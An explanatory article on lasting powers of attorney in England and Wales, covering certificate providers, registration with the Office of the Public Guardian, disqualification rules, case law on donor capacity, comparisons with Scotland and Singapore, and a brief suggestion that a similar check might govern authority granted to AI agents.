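# Lasting powers of attorney in England and Wales: the certificate provider, the public register, and whether the same check could govern grants of authority to AI

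## What is a lasting power of attorney?

A person in England or Wales (the donor) can sign a lasting power of attorney (LPA), a legal document that lets someone they choose (the attorney) make decisions for them about their money, or about their health and care. The attorney's authority can continue after the donor has lost the mental capacity to make those decisions. The attorney need not be a lawyer and is usually a relative or friend. Parliament created LPAs in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, and people have been able to make them since 1 October 2007.

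The Act sets two conditions that most private documents don't have to meet. An independent person, the certificate provider, must certify that the donor understands the power and is not under pressure to give it. The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), a government agency, must then add the document to its register before the attorney can use it. The two older kinds of power of attorney each failed donors in a different way, and that history helps explain both conditions.

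### The ordinary power and its defect

An ordinary power of attorney is legally an agency created by deed. The donor signs a formal document, and the attorney can then sign, pay and sell in the donor's name. People use it mostly for convenience. The Law Commission, the statutory law reform body, gave typical examples in *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1993): donors who are abroad when a transaction has to complete, or who cannot physically get to the bank. These donors keep all their own powers and can cancel the attorney's authority at any time, even by doing something inconsistent with it.

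At common law, however, the agency ended when the donor lost mental capacity, as Mr Justice Lewison (2009) explained in *J, Re (Enduring Power of Attorney)*. The rule has some logic, since a donor who has lost capacity can no longer supervise or dismiss an agent. But it meant that if a father gave his daughter a power, it lapsed just when he could no longer manage without her. The family then had to ask the Court of Protection, which deals with the affairs of people who lack capacity, to appoint a receiver. Bartlett (1997), in *The Consequences of Incapacity*, called this a relatively crude intervention. The court took control of the whole estate, so someone who could still run a current account but not a share portfolio lost control of both.

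### The enduring power, 1985 to 2007

The Law Commission proposed a remedy in 1983, and Parliament adopted it in the Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985, which came into force in March 1986. An enduring power of attorney (EPA) survived the donor's loss of capacity, but it covered only property and financial affairs. The attorney could use it from the day of signing unless the donor included a restriction.

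The enduring power of attorney had safeguards. The donor had to use a prescribed form and certify having read its explanatory notes, and donor and attorney each had to sign before a witness. The main protection applied later, when an attorney who had reason to believe that the donor was becoming mentally incapable had to notify the donor and certain relatives, and then apply to the Court of Protection for registration. Under section 1 of the *Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985*, incapacity suspended the attorney's authority until the court registered the power, apart from a limited authority to act while the application was pending and anything the court itself authorised. The court had to register the power unless someone established one of a fixed set of objections. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, confirms that the court could also call for the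 attorney's accounts at its discretion.

The weakness was that registration depended on the attorney reporting that the donor's mind was failing, and a dishonest attorney had every reason to keep quiet. The document looked the same before and after the donor lost capacity, so a bank clerk had no way of telling whether this had happened. Many people who responded to the Law Commission argued that registration burdened conscientious attorneys, who would have behaved well without it, and did nothing to stop the others. The court did not usually ask for independent medical evidence. A research team under Stephen Cretney, reporting to the Lord Chancellor's Department in 1991, could find "no clear indication of what registration is designed to achieve".

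No one independent had to check that the donor understood an enduring power of attorney (EPA) when they signed it. The form was simple, but by the Court of Protection's own count, 98.4% of the EPAs that reached it gave general authority over all the donor's property and affairs. Because the form was so simple, a donor needed little mental capacity to sign it. The courts had accepted in 1988 that a person could validly make an EPA while already incapable of managing their affairs, so a donor might sign on the same day that the attorney began the registration procedure. Solicitors drafted most EPAs, but Cretney's team suggested that they did not always see the donor first, and that it was not always clear whether they were acting for the donor or the attorney.

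Late registration also harmed honest families. In the case before Lewison, a Mr J signed an EPA in February 2007 naming his wife as attorney and, if she could not act, his three sons. By the time she tried to register it, he had lost capacity, and the Public Guardian, the official who heads the OPG, considered the form invalid because it named attorneys in succession. Lewison accepted the wife's reading of the law. He also pointed out that, in general, officials first looked at an EPA when it was probably too late for the donor to sign another, and that a defective form then left the family with a court-appointed deputy (the modern receiver), which is slower, more expensive and more public.

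### How the certificate and the register came in

By then the Law Commission had been reviewing the wider law of incapacity since 1989. According to its *Mental Incapacity* project page, the review began after the Law Society had pressed for one and a Court of Appeal case had shown that nobody, not even a court, could consent to medical treatment for an adult who lacked capacity. The Commission's 1993 paper addressed the failings of the EPA and suggested moving the protection earlier, to the time of signing. A solicitor and a doctor would each certify that they had recently seen the donor, had explained the document, and thought that the donor understood it. The Commission thought registration achieved little and suggested abolishing it.

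The final report, *Mental Incapacity*, published on 1 March 1995, took a different approach to registration. It proposed a "continuing power of attorney" which, according to Bartlett, would have no effect until registered, with notice to the donor and up to two other people the donor chose. If any of them objected, the power would need a court order. The new power would also be broader than the EPA. Benbow and Jones's 1996 summary for psychiatrists, *Mental incapacity*, describes it as covering welfare and health care as well as property, and as requiring the attorney to act in the donor's best interests.

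It took another decade to become law. Governments consulted again in 1997 and issued a policy statement in 1999, and a draft Bill went to a joint committee of both Houses in June 2003, as Hansard (2003) records. The Law Gazette reported that the committee wanted much tougher safeguards against financial abuse. In a June 2004 statement on the *Mental Capacity Bill*, recorded in Hansard, a minister told Parliament that the Public Guardian would register LPAs and work with the police and social services on concerns about abuse. The Act received Royal Assent on 7 April 2005.

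Parliament adopted both the certificate, an idea from 1993, and registration, an idea from 1995. It loosened the 1993 version, so the certificate needs only one signatory, who need not be a solicitor or a doctor. An LPA confers no authority until it is registered, whereas an EPA needs registration only once the donor's capacity is failing. The Law Society's *Lasting powers of attorney* (2022), a practice note for solicitors, treats this as a major difference. An attorney therefore gains nothing by hiding an unregistered LPA. If the donor applies to register it soon after signing, mistakes are found while there is still time to make a new one.

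Registration and the certificate serve different purposes. Registration alone would have closed the loophole for attorneys who never registered, but the OPG would have learned little from it about what happened when the donor signed. Only someone who had spoken to the donor could help with that. *Lasting powers of attorney in the news*, by the legal education charity The Transparency Project, describes the certificate as "a sort of notarial requirement" and relatively unfamiliar in English law, which has mostly let adults sign what they like.

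People who signed EPAs before October 2007 can still rely on them, under the old rules. Nobody can make a new one.

### Two kinds of LPA

A donor can make an LPA for property and financial affairs, an LPA for health and welfare, or both, each on its own form. The first covers bank accounts, bills, benefits, investments and the sale of a home. The second covers medical treatment, care homes and daily matters such as what the donor eats and wears.

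The two types of LPA differ in when the attorney can act. With a property and financial affairs LPA, the donor chooses whether the attorney can act as soon as the OPG has registered it or only after the donor loses capacity. If the donor chooses the first option and still has capacity, the attorney needs the donor's permission, according to the OPG's guide, *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney*. A health and welfare attorney can make only decisions that the donor lacks the capacity to make. Even then, the attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the LPA expressly allows it, according to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005).

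### Capacity and best interests

A donor must have capacity to make an LPA, and many of the attorney's powers take effect only when the donor loses it. Under section 1 of the Act, everyone is presumed to have capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it. Others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to do so, and must not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision.

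Sections 2 and 3 then give a definition in two parts, and a person lacks capacity only if both are met:

- **Inability to decide.** At the time in question, the person cannot understand the relevant information, or cannot retain it for long enough, or cannot use or weigh it, or cannot communicate a decision by any means. Failing on any one of these is enough.
- **A cause in the mind or brain.** The inability results from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the person's mind or brain, whether permanent or temporary.

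So neither a diagnosis of dementia nor a habit of making bad investments is enough to show that someone lacks capacity. The test also applies to a particular decision at a particular time. The OPG's guide gives the example of someone who can choose what to have for dinner but cannot arrange home insurance. This was a change from the law on EPAs, under which the test was whether the donor could manage their property and affairs in general. The newer test also allows for people whose capacity comes and goes. However, the definition does not cover pressure from other people. A donor can have full capacity and still sign because a son is pressuring them, so the certificate has to deal with pressure separately.

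Attorneys must follow the principles in section 1 and act in the donor's best interests. The Act does not define best interests, but section 4 sets out a method for determining them, which comes from the 1995 report. The attorney considers the donor's past and present wishes, involves the donor as far as possible, and takes account of the views of people close to the donor. Section 1 adds that the attorney must consider whether a less restrictive course would do. Under section 4(9) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005), an attorney who has taken these steps complies if they reasonably believe that the decision is in the donor's best interests, even if they are wrong.

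That standard is fairly lenient, and nobody routinely checks whether attorneys meet it. Court-appointed deputies report to the OPG every year, but the OPG generally looks into an attorney's conduct only when somebody raises a concern. The checks made before the power comes into use therefore matter a good deal.

### The people and the steps

Besides the donor, the attorneys and the certificate provider, an LPA needs witnesses to the signatures of the donor and the attorneys. The donor may add replacement attorneys, who step in if an original attorney can no longer act, and people to notify, who hear of the application to register and can object. The OPG handles registration and investigates concerns. The Court of Protection rules on disputes about capacity and about whether an LPA is valid. The usual order is as follows:

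1. The donor chooses the attorneys and fills in the form, on paper or online.
2. The donor signs in front of a witness.
3. The certificate provider speaks to the donor and signs the certificate.
4. The attorneys sign, each in front of a witness, ideally on the same day.
5. The donor or an attorney tells any people to notify and applies to the OPG.
6. The OPG registers the LPA, if it finds no defect and no objection succeeds.
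7. The attorney uses it, at once or when the donor loses capacity, depending on the kind of LPA and the donor's choice.

A document that does not comply with the Act's rules on making and registering an LPA is not an LPA, and under section 9 it confers no authority.

### Scale

At the end of March 2026 the register held 10,620,245 LPAs and EPAs, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). It had passed 10 million the previous October. The number of donors is smaller, because many make both kinds of LPA. The OPG received 1,589,500 applications during the year, or about 6,300 every working day, mostly from people planning ahead. In 2006, the last full year of the old system, the Court of Protection registered 19,480 EPAs, according to the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong. Comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the growth in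 use, because an EPA needed registration only when its donor was losing capacity, and a great many were never registered.

AI agents are AI systems that spend money or change records for a user with little step-by-step direction. They raise a related problem, because a user may not grasp how much authority they are handing over and may not be watching when the agent uses it. For nineteen years, English law has required an outsider to certify that the person making a lasting power of attorney understands it, and has required the document to be registered, before the far-reaching authority it grants takes effect. The record of these requirements offers some evidence on whether a similar check could work for AI.

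## Who may certify a lasting power of attorney?

Parliament fixed the content of the certificate in Schedule 1 to the Mental Capacity Act, at paragraph 2(1)(e). The certificate provider states that, in their opinion, at the time when the donor signs the document:

- the donor understands what the document is for and how much authority it gives the attorney;
- nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to induce the donor to create an LPA;
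- nothing else would prevent the document from creating an LPA.

These matters require different kinds of knowledge. A stranger can often find out in an ordinary conversation whether a donor understands the document. Pressure is harder to spot in a single meeting, because a donor who is afraid of her son may say that everything is fine. Someone who has watched the family for years is more likely to notice. The last matter is partly a question of law. A neighbour may not know, for example, that a donor under 18 cannot make an LPA, or that a bankrupt cannot be an attorney for property and financial affairs.

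The certificate is only an opinion, so the Court of Protection can still find that the donor lacked capacity. But the provider must actually hold that opinion, as Mrs Justice Lieven confirmed on appeal in *TA v The Public Guardian* (WTLR, 2024).

The Act specifies the signer only as "a person of a prescribed description". The Lord Chancellor set out that description in regulation 8 of *The Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* (2007).

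### Acquaintance or expertise

A person can qualify under regulation 8 by knowing the donor or by having relevant professional skills. Either way, the donor must have chosen them.

An acquaintance may certify the power if they have known the donor personally for at least the two years up to the date they sign the certificate. An old colleague who met the donor again last spring after a decade without contact therefore doesn't qualify. The regulation requires nothing else of an acquaintance, who needs no training or legal knowledge and doesn't have to consider themselves competent to judge whether the donor understands the document.

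The professional route has no minimum period of acquaintance, and donor and provider can meet for the first time on the day. The provider must instead reasonably consider that, because of their professional skills and expertise, they are competent to make the judgments in the certificate. Regulation 8 gives four examples of people who qualify:

- a registered health care professional;
- a barrister, solicitor or advocate from any part of the United Kingdom;
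- a registered social worker;
- an independent mental capacity advocate, who supports and represents people lacking capacity when certain serious decisions are made about them.

The list is wide. "Registered health care professional" covers every profession under the health regulators that the regulation refers to, so it includes dentists and optometrists as well as psychiatrists. A solicitor qualifies whatever their field. Because the listed professions are only examples, people outside them can qualify if they reasonably think themselves competent. This is what will writers rely on, and anyone in England and Wales can set up in that business without a licence or a qualification.

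Nobody approves certificate providers in advance or keeps an official list of them. Professionals assess their own competence when they agree to sign. A court can later disagree with them because of the word "reasonably", but until this year there was little guidance on when it would.

### Who is disqualified

Regulation 8(3) excludes some people who would otherwise qualify by either route. It gives no reasons, but most of the conflicts of interest are obvious.

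- **A family member of the donor.** Relatives often stand to inherit, and they may have strong views on which of them should be in charge. A relative may also be the source of the pressure.
- **An attorney under the LPA.** Attorneys would be certifying their own appointment.
- **An attorney under any other LPA or EPA that the donor has made, even one since revoked.** Without this rule, two friends could each certify the other's appointment, one for money and the other for health. The rule also excludes a former attorney, who may resent being replaced.
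- **A family member of an attorney.** An attorney's husband may share in whatever the attorney gains, and he is unlikely to tell his wife that he won't sign.
- **A director or employee of a trust corporation that is to be an attorney.** A trust corporation is a company that manages property for others, usually for a fee. Its staff would be certifying the company's own business.
- **A business partner or employee of the donor or of an attorney.** An employee may find it hard to question the employer's understanding, or to refuse the employer's request for a signature. The rule also stops a solicitor who is going to be the attorney from asking a partner in the same firm to certify.
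- **An owner, director, manager or employee of a care home where the donor is living when the LPA is made.** The home receives fees from the donor's money and controls much of the donor's daily life. Its staff may also prefer an attorney who doesn't complain.
- **A family member of any of those care home people.** Otherwise the manager's wife could sign in the manager's place.

The list excludes people by category, so it rules out some who would be suitable. A sister who wants nothing from the donor and has quarrelled with the attorney for years might be an excellent check on him, but she can't sign the certificate. The advantage is that a donor can see from the list who is excluded, and nobody needs to investigate anyone's motives.

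The rules also let some people with an obvious interest certify, and rely on their honesty. A friend who will inherit the donor's house may certify, as may the attorney's best friend or a neighbour to whom the donor owes money. The care home rule uses a statutory definition of a care home, so it doesn't cover hospital wards or agencies that send carers to the donor's house. The rule against employees excludes a carer whom the donor employs directly, but not one who does the same work for an agency.

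The Regulations define "care home", "registered health care professional" and "registered social worker", but they don't define "family member". In *Re Kittle* in 2009, the Court of Protection held that a cousin was not a family member for this purpose. Under the OPG's guide, which takes a broad view of closer ties, donors should not use in-laws, step-relatives or unmarried partners as certificate providers.

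The resulting boundary is odd, because a cousin who grew up in the donor's house can certify but a son-in-law who barely knows her can't. Still, the decision helps people with few friends left, whose only option outside the family may be a professional who charges.

A certificate from a disqualified person doesn't meet the requirements of Schedule 1. If the donor has lost capacity by the time anyone notices the mistake, they can't sign a new power of attorney.

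### When some donors needed two certificates

A donor can name up to five people to notify. Regulation 7 originally required a donor who named nobody to get certificates from two different people. The second certificate provider partly made up for the absence of relatives or friends who might have raised concerns.

In July 2015, when the government introduced simpler forms, it removed the requirement that a donor with nobody to notify have two certificate providers. The requirement was a burden, since such a donor may also struggle to find two suitable people to certify. But these isolated donors also had the fewest people watching over them, and the change left them with one check fewer.

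The Regulations also don't stop the certificate provider from witnessing the donor's signature. A donor can therefore make a valid LPA with only one other person involved besides the attorneys and whoever witnesses their signatures. If there are two attorneys, they can witness each other's signatures, so no other witness is needed. The OPG writes to the donor before registering the LPA but doesn't meet anyone, so in such a case the safeguards depend almost entirely on the certificate provider.

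### The Cornford cases

In 2026 the Court of Protection considered what happens when a certificate provider turns out to have been a fraudster. In [2026] EWCOP 47, Her Honour Judge Hilder, the court's senior judge, cancelled six LPAs made by three donors. She heard these as test cases, and another 24 cases are waiting to be considered in light of her ruling. Rose (2026) describes the ruling in *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"*, written for Legal Futures, a news site for the legal profession.

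The certificate provider in all six was Robert Cornford. In 2013, under the name Robert Clive Pannell, he was convicted of defrauding a company and its creditors and sentenced to five years in prison. He was also disqualified from being a company director for seven years, and in 2016 he undertook to the Insolvency Service not to act as one until 2029. He changed his name the same year and has since been a director, in breach of both the order and the undertaking.

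After prison he went into business as a will writer and estate planner. He told the court that he had trained with The Will Writing Partnership. From June 2020 to January 2023 he belonged to the Society of Will Writers, a trade body with voluntary membership. He certified the LPAs in late 2020 or early 2021. All three donors chose him as a professional rather than as an acquaintance, and one of them had met him at a market stall.

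The case began when a county court judge raised concerns with Hilder that Cornford was writing wills and certifying LPAs. Hilder ordered the OPG to investigate, and its investigation led to the proceedings.

Membership of the Society gave limited assurance of good character, because applicants didn't have to disclose previous names or spent convictions (older convictions that people may legally withhold for most purposes). Someone who had changed his name could therefore pass unnoticed. The Society's stated purpose includes vetting practitioners through "stringent entry and ongoing requirements", and its managing director, Anthony Belcher, wrote to the OPG that it would not admit anyone who had committed fraud. His emails were the court's only evidence from the Society.

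Cornford said he had joined as an affiliate member without filling in a form, and that nobody had asked him about convictions. He said he later confirmed his conviction to Belcher in person and kept his membership until he cancelled it himself, rather than comply with recommendations made after a consumer complained. Hilder called the gap in the Society's procedures a "procedural lacuna" and told the Society to address it if it wanted people to take its stated purpose seriously.

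The legal issue was whether Cornford could reasonably have considered that his professional skills and expertise made him competent to make the judgments in the certificate. He argued that he had been punished and that the law should let him rebuild his life. But his conviction did not become spent until November 2025, more than four years after he signed. Hilder found that he had been evasive about the conviction. She saw a "significant dissonance" between his view of himself and what his criminal record indicated, and concluded that a fraud conviction was incompatible with being a certificate provider.

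So competence in regulation 8 involves more than knowing how LPAs work. This seems right, because the provider certifies, among other things, that nobody is using fraud on the donor, and banks, hospitals and relatives rely on that opinion without being able to check it. They have no good reason to trust such an opinion from a man with a fraud conviction, even though he may be good at recognising fraud.

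It is less clear how far the reasoning extends. Only the professional route requires competence. A friend with the same conviction who had known the donor for two years would satisfy the wording of the acquaintance route, and the list of disqualifications doesn't include criminal convictions. It is also unclear whether the reasoning covers offences other than fraud, or convictions that were already spent when the provider signed. The 24 remaining cases may settle some of these questions, although they arise from the same facts.

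The ruling also shows that donors bear the consequences when a certificate provider was not entitled to act. These donors had done what the law required and could hardly have discovered the man's conviction, since he had changed his name. They lost their LPAs about five years after making them, and any who have since lost capacity may now need a court-appointed deputy.

### Should only regulated professionals certify?

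Some practitioners would allow only members of regulated professions to certify, by either route. The Law Commission made a similar proposal in 1993, which called for two professional certificates.

The case for using professionals starts from the difficulty of the task. The provider has to judge whether the donor understands a legal document, and look out for pressure that both the donor and the attorney may be hiding. Few lay people have done anything like it. A friend may also find it embarrassing to question the donor closely, and very awkward to refuse to sign. Professionals are more used to refusing. They normally have insurance, they keep notes that a court can read years later, and a regulator can discipline them.

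The government declined to restrict the role in 2022, citing cost and access. The Ministry of Justice's *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney* (2022), its response to a consultation on reform, lists keeping LPAs "as affordable as possible for all people in society" as one of the project's aims. Registration then cost £82. A friend signs for free, but even a modest professional fee could have doubled the price of an LPA for a donor who fills in the form at home.

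If each of the OPG's roughly 1.6 million applications in 2025 to 2026 had required a £100 certificate, the fees would have totalled about £160 million. The extra cost would be lower, because many donors already pay a solicitor and one meeting can cover both kinds of LPA. Most of it would fall on people who now pay nothing for certification. Some of them would presumably delay making an LPA or never make one, leaving them without an attorney if they lost capacity.

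Practitioners reply that the fee should be compared with the cost of a defective LPA, which can lead to a court case, a deputyship or the loss of the donor's savings, each far more expensive than a certificate. But only some LPAs go wrong, while every donor would pay the fee, so the argument depends on how many defective LPAs a professional would have stopped. Nobody seems to have a good figure for that.

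The consultation was poorly placed to supply one. It drew 313 responses, and of the 132 from individuals with a professional interest, 81 came from solicitors. Solicitors would gain work from a professional-only rule, but they also see many of the failures and may still be right. The responses included very little from lay certificate providers. Only two of the 123 members of the public who replied gave having been a certificate provider as their main reason for interest.

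A stronger objection to the professional rule than cost is that some regulated professionals do the job badly. Legal Futures' *Immigration solicitor certified LPA without checking client's capacity* reports that a father and son walked into the firm of a solicitor named Ugoh in August 2019. The father, a new client, spoke no English, and the son translated. The son asked Ugoh to certify a form, already filled in, that made the son his father's attorney for property and financial affairs. Ugoh signed it without ever speaking to the father separately and charged £100. The son registered the LPA that October.

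Ugoh belonged to one of the professions that regulation 8 gives as examples, and he would have qualified under almost any professional-only rule. A neighbour who spoke the father's language would have been a better choice. It is doubtful that the father really chose Ugoh, as the regulation requires, because the son asked Ugoh to sign.

Regulation did make a difference afterwards. Ugoh was barred from carrying out or supervising any attorney-related work, but Cornford could leave his trade body when he disliked its recommendations and stay in business. A professional rule may therefore do more to stop a bad certificate provider from continuing than to prevent the first bad certificate.

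A narrower reform would leave the acquaintance route unchanged and limit the professional route to people with a statutory regulator. This would have excluded Cornford without affecting donors who ask a friend. The list of eligible professionals would have to go beyond the examples in regulation 8, which omit chartered legal executives even though they are regulated lawyers. The reform would mainly hurt honest will writers and their customers, some of whom would have to pay someone else for the certificate.

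### Scotland and Singapore

Scotland has required a professional certificate for about as long as it has had an equivalent power. Under the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000, a practising solicitor, an advocate or a registered doctor must certify a continuing power of attorney (which covers money and property) or a welfare power of attorney. The certifier must interview the granter (the Scottish term for the donor) immediately before the granter signs.

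The Scottish certifier must also be satisfied that the granter understands the nature and extent of the power. The certifier must base this either on their own knowledge of the granter or on consulting someone else who knows the granter, whom the certificate must name. English law requires either expertise or acquaintance with the donor, so a donor can choose a certifier who has only one. Scottish law requires some of each, which seems to fit better with what a certificate has to cover. A solicitor meeting a new client can't rely only on an hour's impression, and a court can later question the person named in the certificate.

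The Scottish Act is less strict about conflicts of interest, though. It bars the attorney from signing the certificate but has nothing like the English list, which also excludes relatives, employees and care home staff. Parliament opened the role to many more people in England and Wales, so it needed a longer list of exclusions there. In Scotland, the certifier's professional rules guard against some of these conflicts.

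Singapore is a closer comparison because its Mental Capacity Act 2008 follows the English Act in structure and often in wording, including the matters the certificate covers. The main difference is that Singapore's "certificate issuer" must be a practising lawyer, a psychiatrist or a doctor whom its Public Guardian has accredited for the purpose, so a long friendship with the donor does not qualify someone to certify.

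The English list treats every doctor and solicitor as qualified by title alone, a weakness that accreditation addresses. In Singapore, doctors need specific approval, but lawyers don't.

Even so, the stricter rule has not prevented every bad appointment. In 2012 Chung Khin Chun, a wealthy Singaporean widow in her eighties, made an LPA appointing Yang Yin, a former tour guide from China who had moved into her home. Singapore accepts certificates only from qualified issuers, so one must have signed hers. A court revoked the LPA in 2014, and Yang later went to prison for misappropriating S$1.1 million of her money.

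One notorious case is little evidence of how often certificates fail, and there appears to be no published study comparing the three systems. Such a study would be hard to do well, because the number of powers that courts cancel depends on how many relatives complain and how actively each public guardian investigates, as well as on how many powers were bad to begin with. A comparison within England and Wales would be more useful. It could sample LPAs that the court later cancelled for incapacity or undue pressure, and check whether friends had certified a larger share of them than of LPAs overall. Without such evidence, the case for the Scottish or Singaporean rule rests on the belief that professionals are better at certifying, which is plausible, though Ugoh's certificate is a reason for some caution.

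## What must the donor understand?

The Act makes the certificate depend on the donor's understanding but doesn't specify how much is enough. The courts have had to work that out, starting with a case about the older enduring power of attorney (EPA).

### Re K, Re F

In *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (Hoffmann, 1988), the donor understood what an enduring power of attorney was, but a mental disorder left her unable to manage her own property when she signed it. The Master of the Court of Protection refused to register the power. Hoffmann disagreed on appeal, holding that the power was valid if the donor understood "its nature and effect", even if she could not herself have done everything it authorised.

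Hoffmann also said roughly how much understanding this takes. In a passage that appears in Today's Wills and Probate's *Court makes judgment on capacity required to execute an LPA* (2022), he said that nobody could expect a donor to "pass an examination" on the 1985 Act. But it would not be enough for a donor to realise only that the document "gave Cousin William power to look after his property". The donor should ordinarily understand four things:

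1. The attorney will be able to take complete control of the donor's affairs, if the power is that wide.
2. The attorney will in general be able to do anything with the donor's property that the donor could have done, again if the power is that wide.
3. The authority will continue if the donor is or becomes mentally incapable.
4. From then on, the donor can't cancel the power unless the court confirms the cancellation.

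This is a modest standard. According to *In the Matter of JG* (Humphreys, 2026), Hoffmann thought the test of capacity didn't need to be very demanding because the attorney's use of the power was "hedged about on all sides" by the legislation. His argument depends on how good those protections were, and five years later the Law Commission concluded that one of them, registration, achieved little.

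### The list for LPAs

In *Re Collis* in 2010, Senior Judge Lush of the Court of Protection dealt with an application to cancel an LPA because the donor had lacked capacity to make it. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Re Collis (2010) COP 27/10/10*, he used the case to set out the law on capacity to create an LPA, and he drew on Hoffmann's judgment. But only an extract of his own judgment ever became available, and practitioners had little else to go on until June 2022, when Mr Justice Poole decided *The Public Guardian v RI*. The law report in WTLR (2022) gives his list of what a donor needs to understand:

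1. The effect of the LPA. Someone else will be able to make binding decisions about the donor's affairs.
2. Who the attorneys are.
3. The scope of the attorneys' powers, and the fact that the Act restricts how they use them. An attorney who can sell the donor's house must still act in the donor's best interests.
4. When the attorneys can use those powers. Poole mentioned that the donor must first execute the LPA. Since the attorneys can't act before registration either, a donor should presumably know that too.
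5. Which assets the attorneys can deal with.
6. The donor's power to revoke the LPA while they have the capacity to do so.
7. The pros and cons of making this particular LPA, and of not making it.

Much of this restates Hoffmann's points. The sixth item differs because the two kinds of power have different rules on cancellation. The seventh is the main addition, and it makes the test somewhat harder, because a donor could know everything Hoffmann listed without having considered the alternatives.

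Poole also gave a shorter list of what a donor should be able to understand "at the very least". Unlike the longer list, it includes why they want an LPA and why they chose these attorneys. The case concerned property and financial affairs, but the law firm Hill Dickinson, in *Capacity to execute a Lasting Power of Attorney (LPA)*, expects the same principles to apply to health and welfare.

### Applying section 3

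The list sets out the information relevant to the capacity test in section 3 of the Act, but a donor doesn't have to recite it.

Under the Act, a donor can understand that information if they can follow an explanation that suits them, perhaps in simple language or with pictures. A blank look when someone reads out the legal wording of the form therefore proves very little. Donors also don't have to retain the information for long. Someone who has forgotten the meeting by the following week may still have made a valid LPA, although a court may later treat the forgetting as evidence of how poor their memory was on the day.

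Weighing is harder to observe. The donor has to apply the information to their own position, for example by comparing the risk that a son will misuse the money with the trouble of having no attorney. A donor with dementia might repeat an explanation accurately and still be unable to do this. Donors rarely have difficulty communicating the decision.

The certificate records only that the donor understands, which is one part of this test. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2022) points out that a certificate provider could properly certify a donor who understands the LPA but can't weigh the consequences, and who therefore lacks capacity to make it. The Law Society wanted the government to redefine the provider's task as an assessment of capacity. The Ministry of Justice refused, saying that the Act presumes capacity unless there is evidence against it. 39 Essex Chambers suspects that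 the ministry wanted to keep the formal threshold low. It calls that aim laudable, but worries that the OPG registers LPAs on the strength of a certificate that doesn't directly address whether the donor had capacity.

### How far ahead must the donor look?

A donor who gives general authority over their property can't know which decisions the attorney will face in ten years' time, and neither Hoffmann nor Poole required them to. The donor needs to know that the attorney could sell the house, but not whether a sale will ever be necessary or what price would be fair. Poole said that a donor can have capacity without understanding every provision or every possible consequence.

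There is less in the English cases about judging the attorney's skill. The fullest discussion is in the Singapore High Court's *XKG v XKF* (2025), which applies a very similar Act and cites Poole's judgment. The court describes the decision as one that requires no special knowledge but involves more than picking someone trustworthy. The donor has to evaluate whether a possible attorney is suitable for the particular powers, including how competent they are and how well they know the donor's wishes. A kind and sensible nephew may be a good choice to deal with doctors but a bad one to manage investments.

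English courts don't have to follow that ruling, but it fits with Poole's requirement that donors understand why they chose their attorneys. A donor may still knowingly appoint a brother who is bad with money, because an unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity. The donor's capacity is in doubt when they are unable to consider whether the brother is good with money.

*XKG v XKF* also concerned how well donors must know their own assets. The donor had moderate dementia and an estate of about S$17 million, including nearly 20 bank accounts. Around the time she signed, she could name only one bank, and she thought she owned nothing but the home she lived in. The judge at first instance considered it "imperative" that donors have some awareness of what they are entrusting. The man she had appointed replied that no legislation requires a donor to know their whole estate, and that a woman with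 so many assets could easily forget some of them.

The Singapore High Court agreed that a donor doesn't need perfect recall. It used the donor's answers in that case mainly as evidence about her memory, which it found had affected her ability to decide on the LPA. This seems the better approach, because many people with full capacity couldn't list their pensions, but someone who doesn't know she owns several valuable properties will struggle to understand what her attorney could do with them.

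The court also explained that if the standard is too high, people lose the chance to choose who will act for them. If it is too low, families can use an LPA to appoint someone after the donor has lost capacity, and so avoid the court's supervision of deputies.

### Two donors compared

Suppose Joan and Peter are both in their late seventies and have early dementia. Neither can still manage a bank account. Each owns a house and some savings, and wants to make an LPA for property and financial affairs, appointing a daughter. A solicitor explains the document to each twice in plain words, then asks about it.

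| Point | Joan | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Anna will be able to deal with the bank and sign things for her | Ruth will be able to collect his pension this week |
| Attorney | Her daughter Anna | His daughter Ruth |
| Scope | Anna could sell the house, but has to do what is best for Joan | Nobody could ever sell the house unless he signed |
| Timing | Once it is registered, and still "when I'm past it" | Until his cold is better |
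| Assets | The house, her pension and her savings, though she isn't sure how much she has | The money in his wallet |
| Revocation | She can cancel it while she still understands it | He doesn't know |
| Pros and cons | Anna is busy and dislikes paperwork, but otherwise a court might have to pick someone | Ruth says it is a good idea |

Joan meets the standard. She is vague about amounts and may have forgotten the conversation by the evening, but she knows what she is handing over and has thought about whether Anna can do it. Peter doesn't meet it, at least on that day. He knows who Ruth is and trusts her, perhaps with good reason, but that leaves him in the same position as the donor who knew only about Cousin William. His mistake about the house is the most serious, because it concerns the largest thing Ruth could do without him.

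The Act requires people to take all practicable steps to help Peter decide, so the solicitor should ask him again when he is well, perhaps with pictures or at a better time of day.

### Donors who cannot manage their own affairs

Joan can't run her bank account but can still make an LPA, because choosing someone to manage her money is different from managing it herself, and often easier. Hoffmann saw "no logical reason" why a person who couldn't exercise her powers should be unable to confer them on someone else. If donors had to be able to manage their own money, many people would lose the right to choose an attorney just when they began to need one.

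A recent case from Northern Ireland, where people still make EPAs, applied this to a large sum. JG, a 30-year-old man with cerebral palsy and a learning disability, had received about £3.24 million in damages for medical negligence. The court held the money, and court-appointed controllers (similar to deputies) managed his affairs. He was frustrated at how hard it was to get at his own money. Delays in releasing funds had kept his swimming pool out of use for two years.

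In April 2024 a Dr English found that JG lacked capacity to make an EPA, but that he was gaining experience with money and might acquire that capacity. When she reassessed him that October, he understood all four of Hoffmann's points. He then appointed his mother and a law firm's trust company. A court official, the Master, refused to register the power, partly because it would take the money out of the court's protection.

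Humphreys reversed that decision in April 2026, after a second expert also found that JG had capacity. The earlier finding that JG couldn't manage his affairs didn't prevent him from making the power, and the court didn't have to ask whether registration was in JG's best interests. Humphreys noted that the court could still call for accounts and give the attorneys directions.

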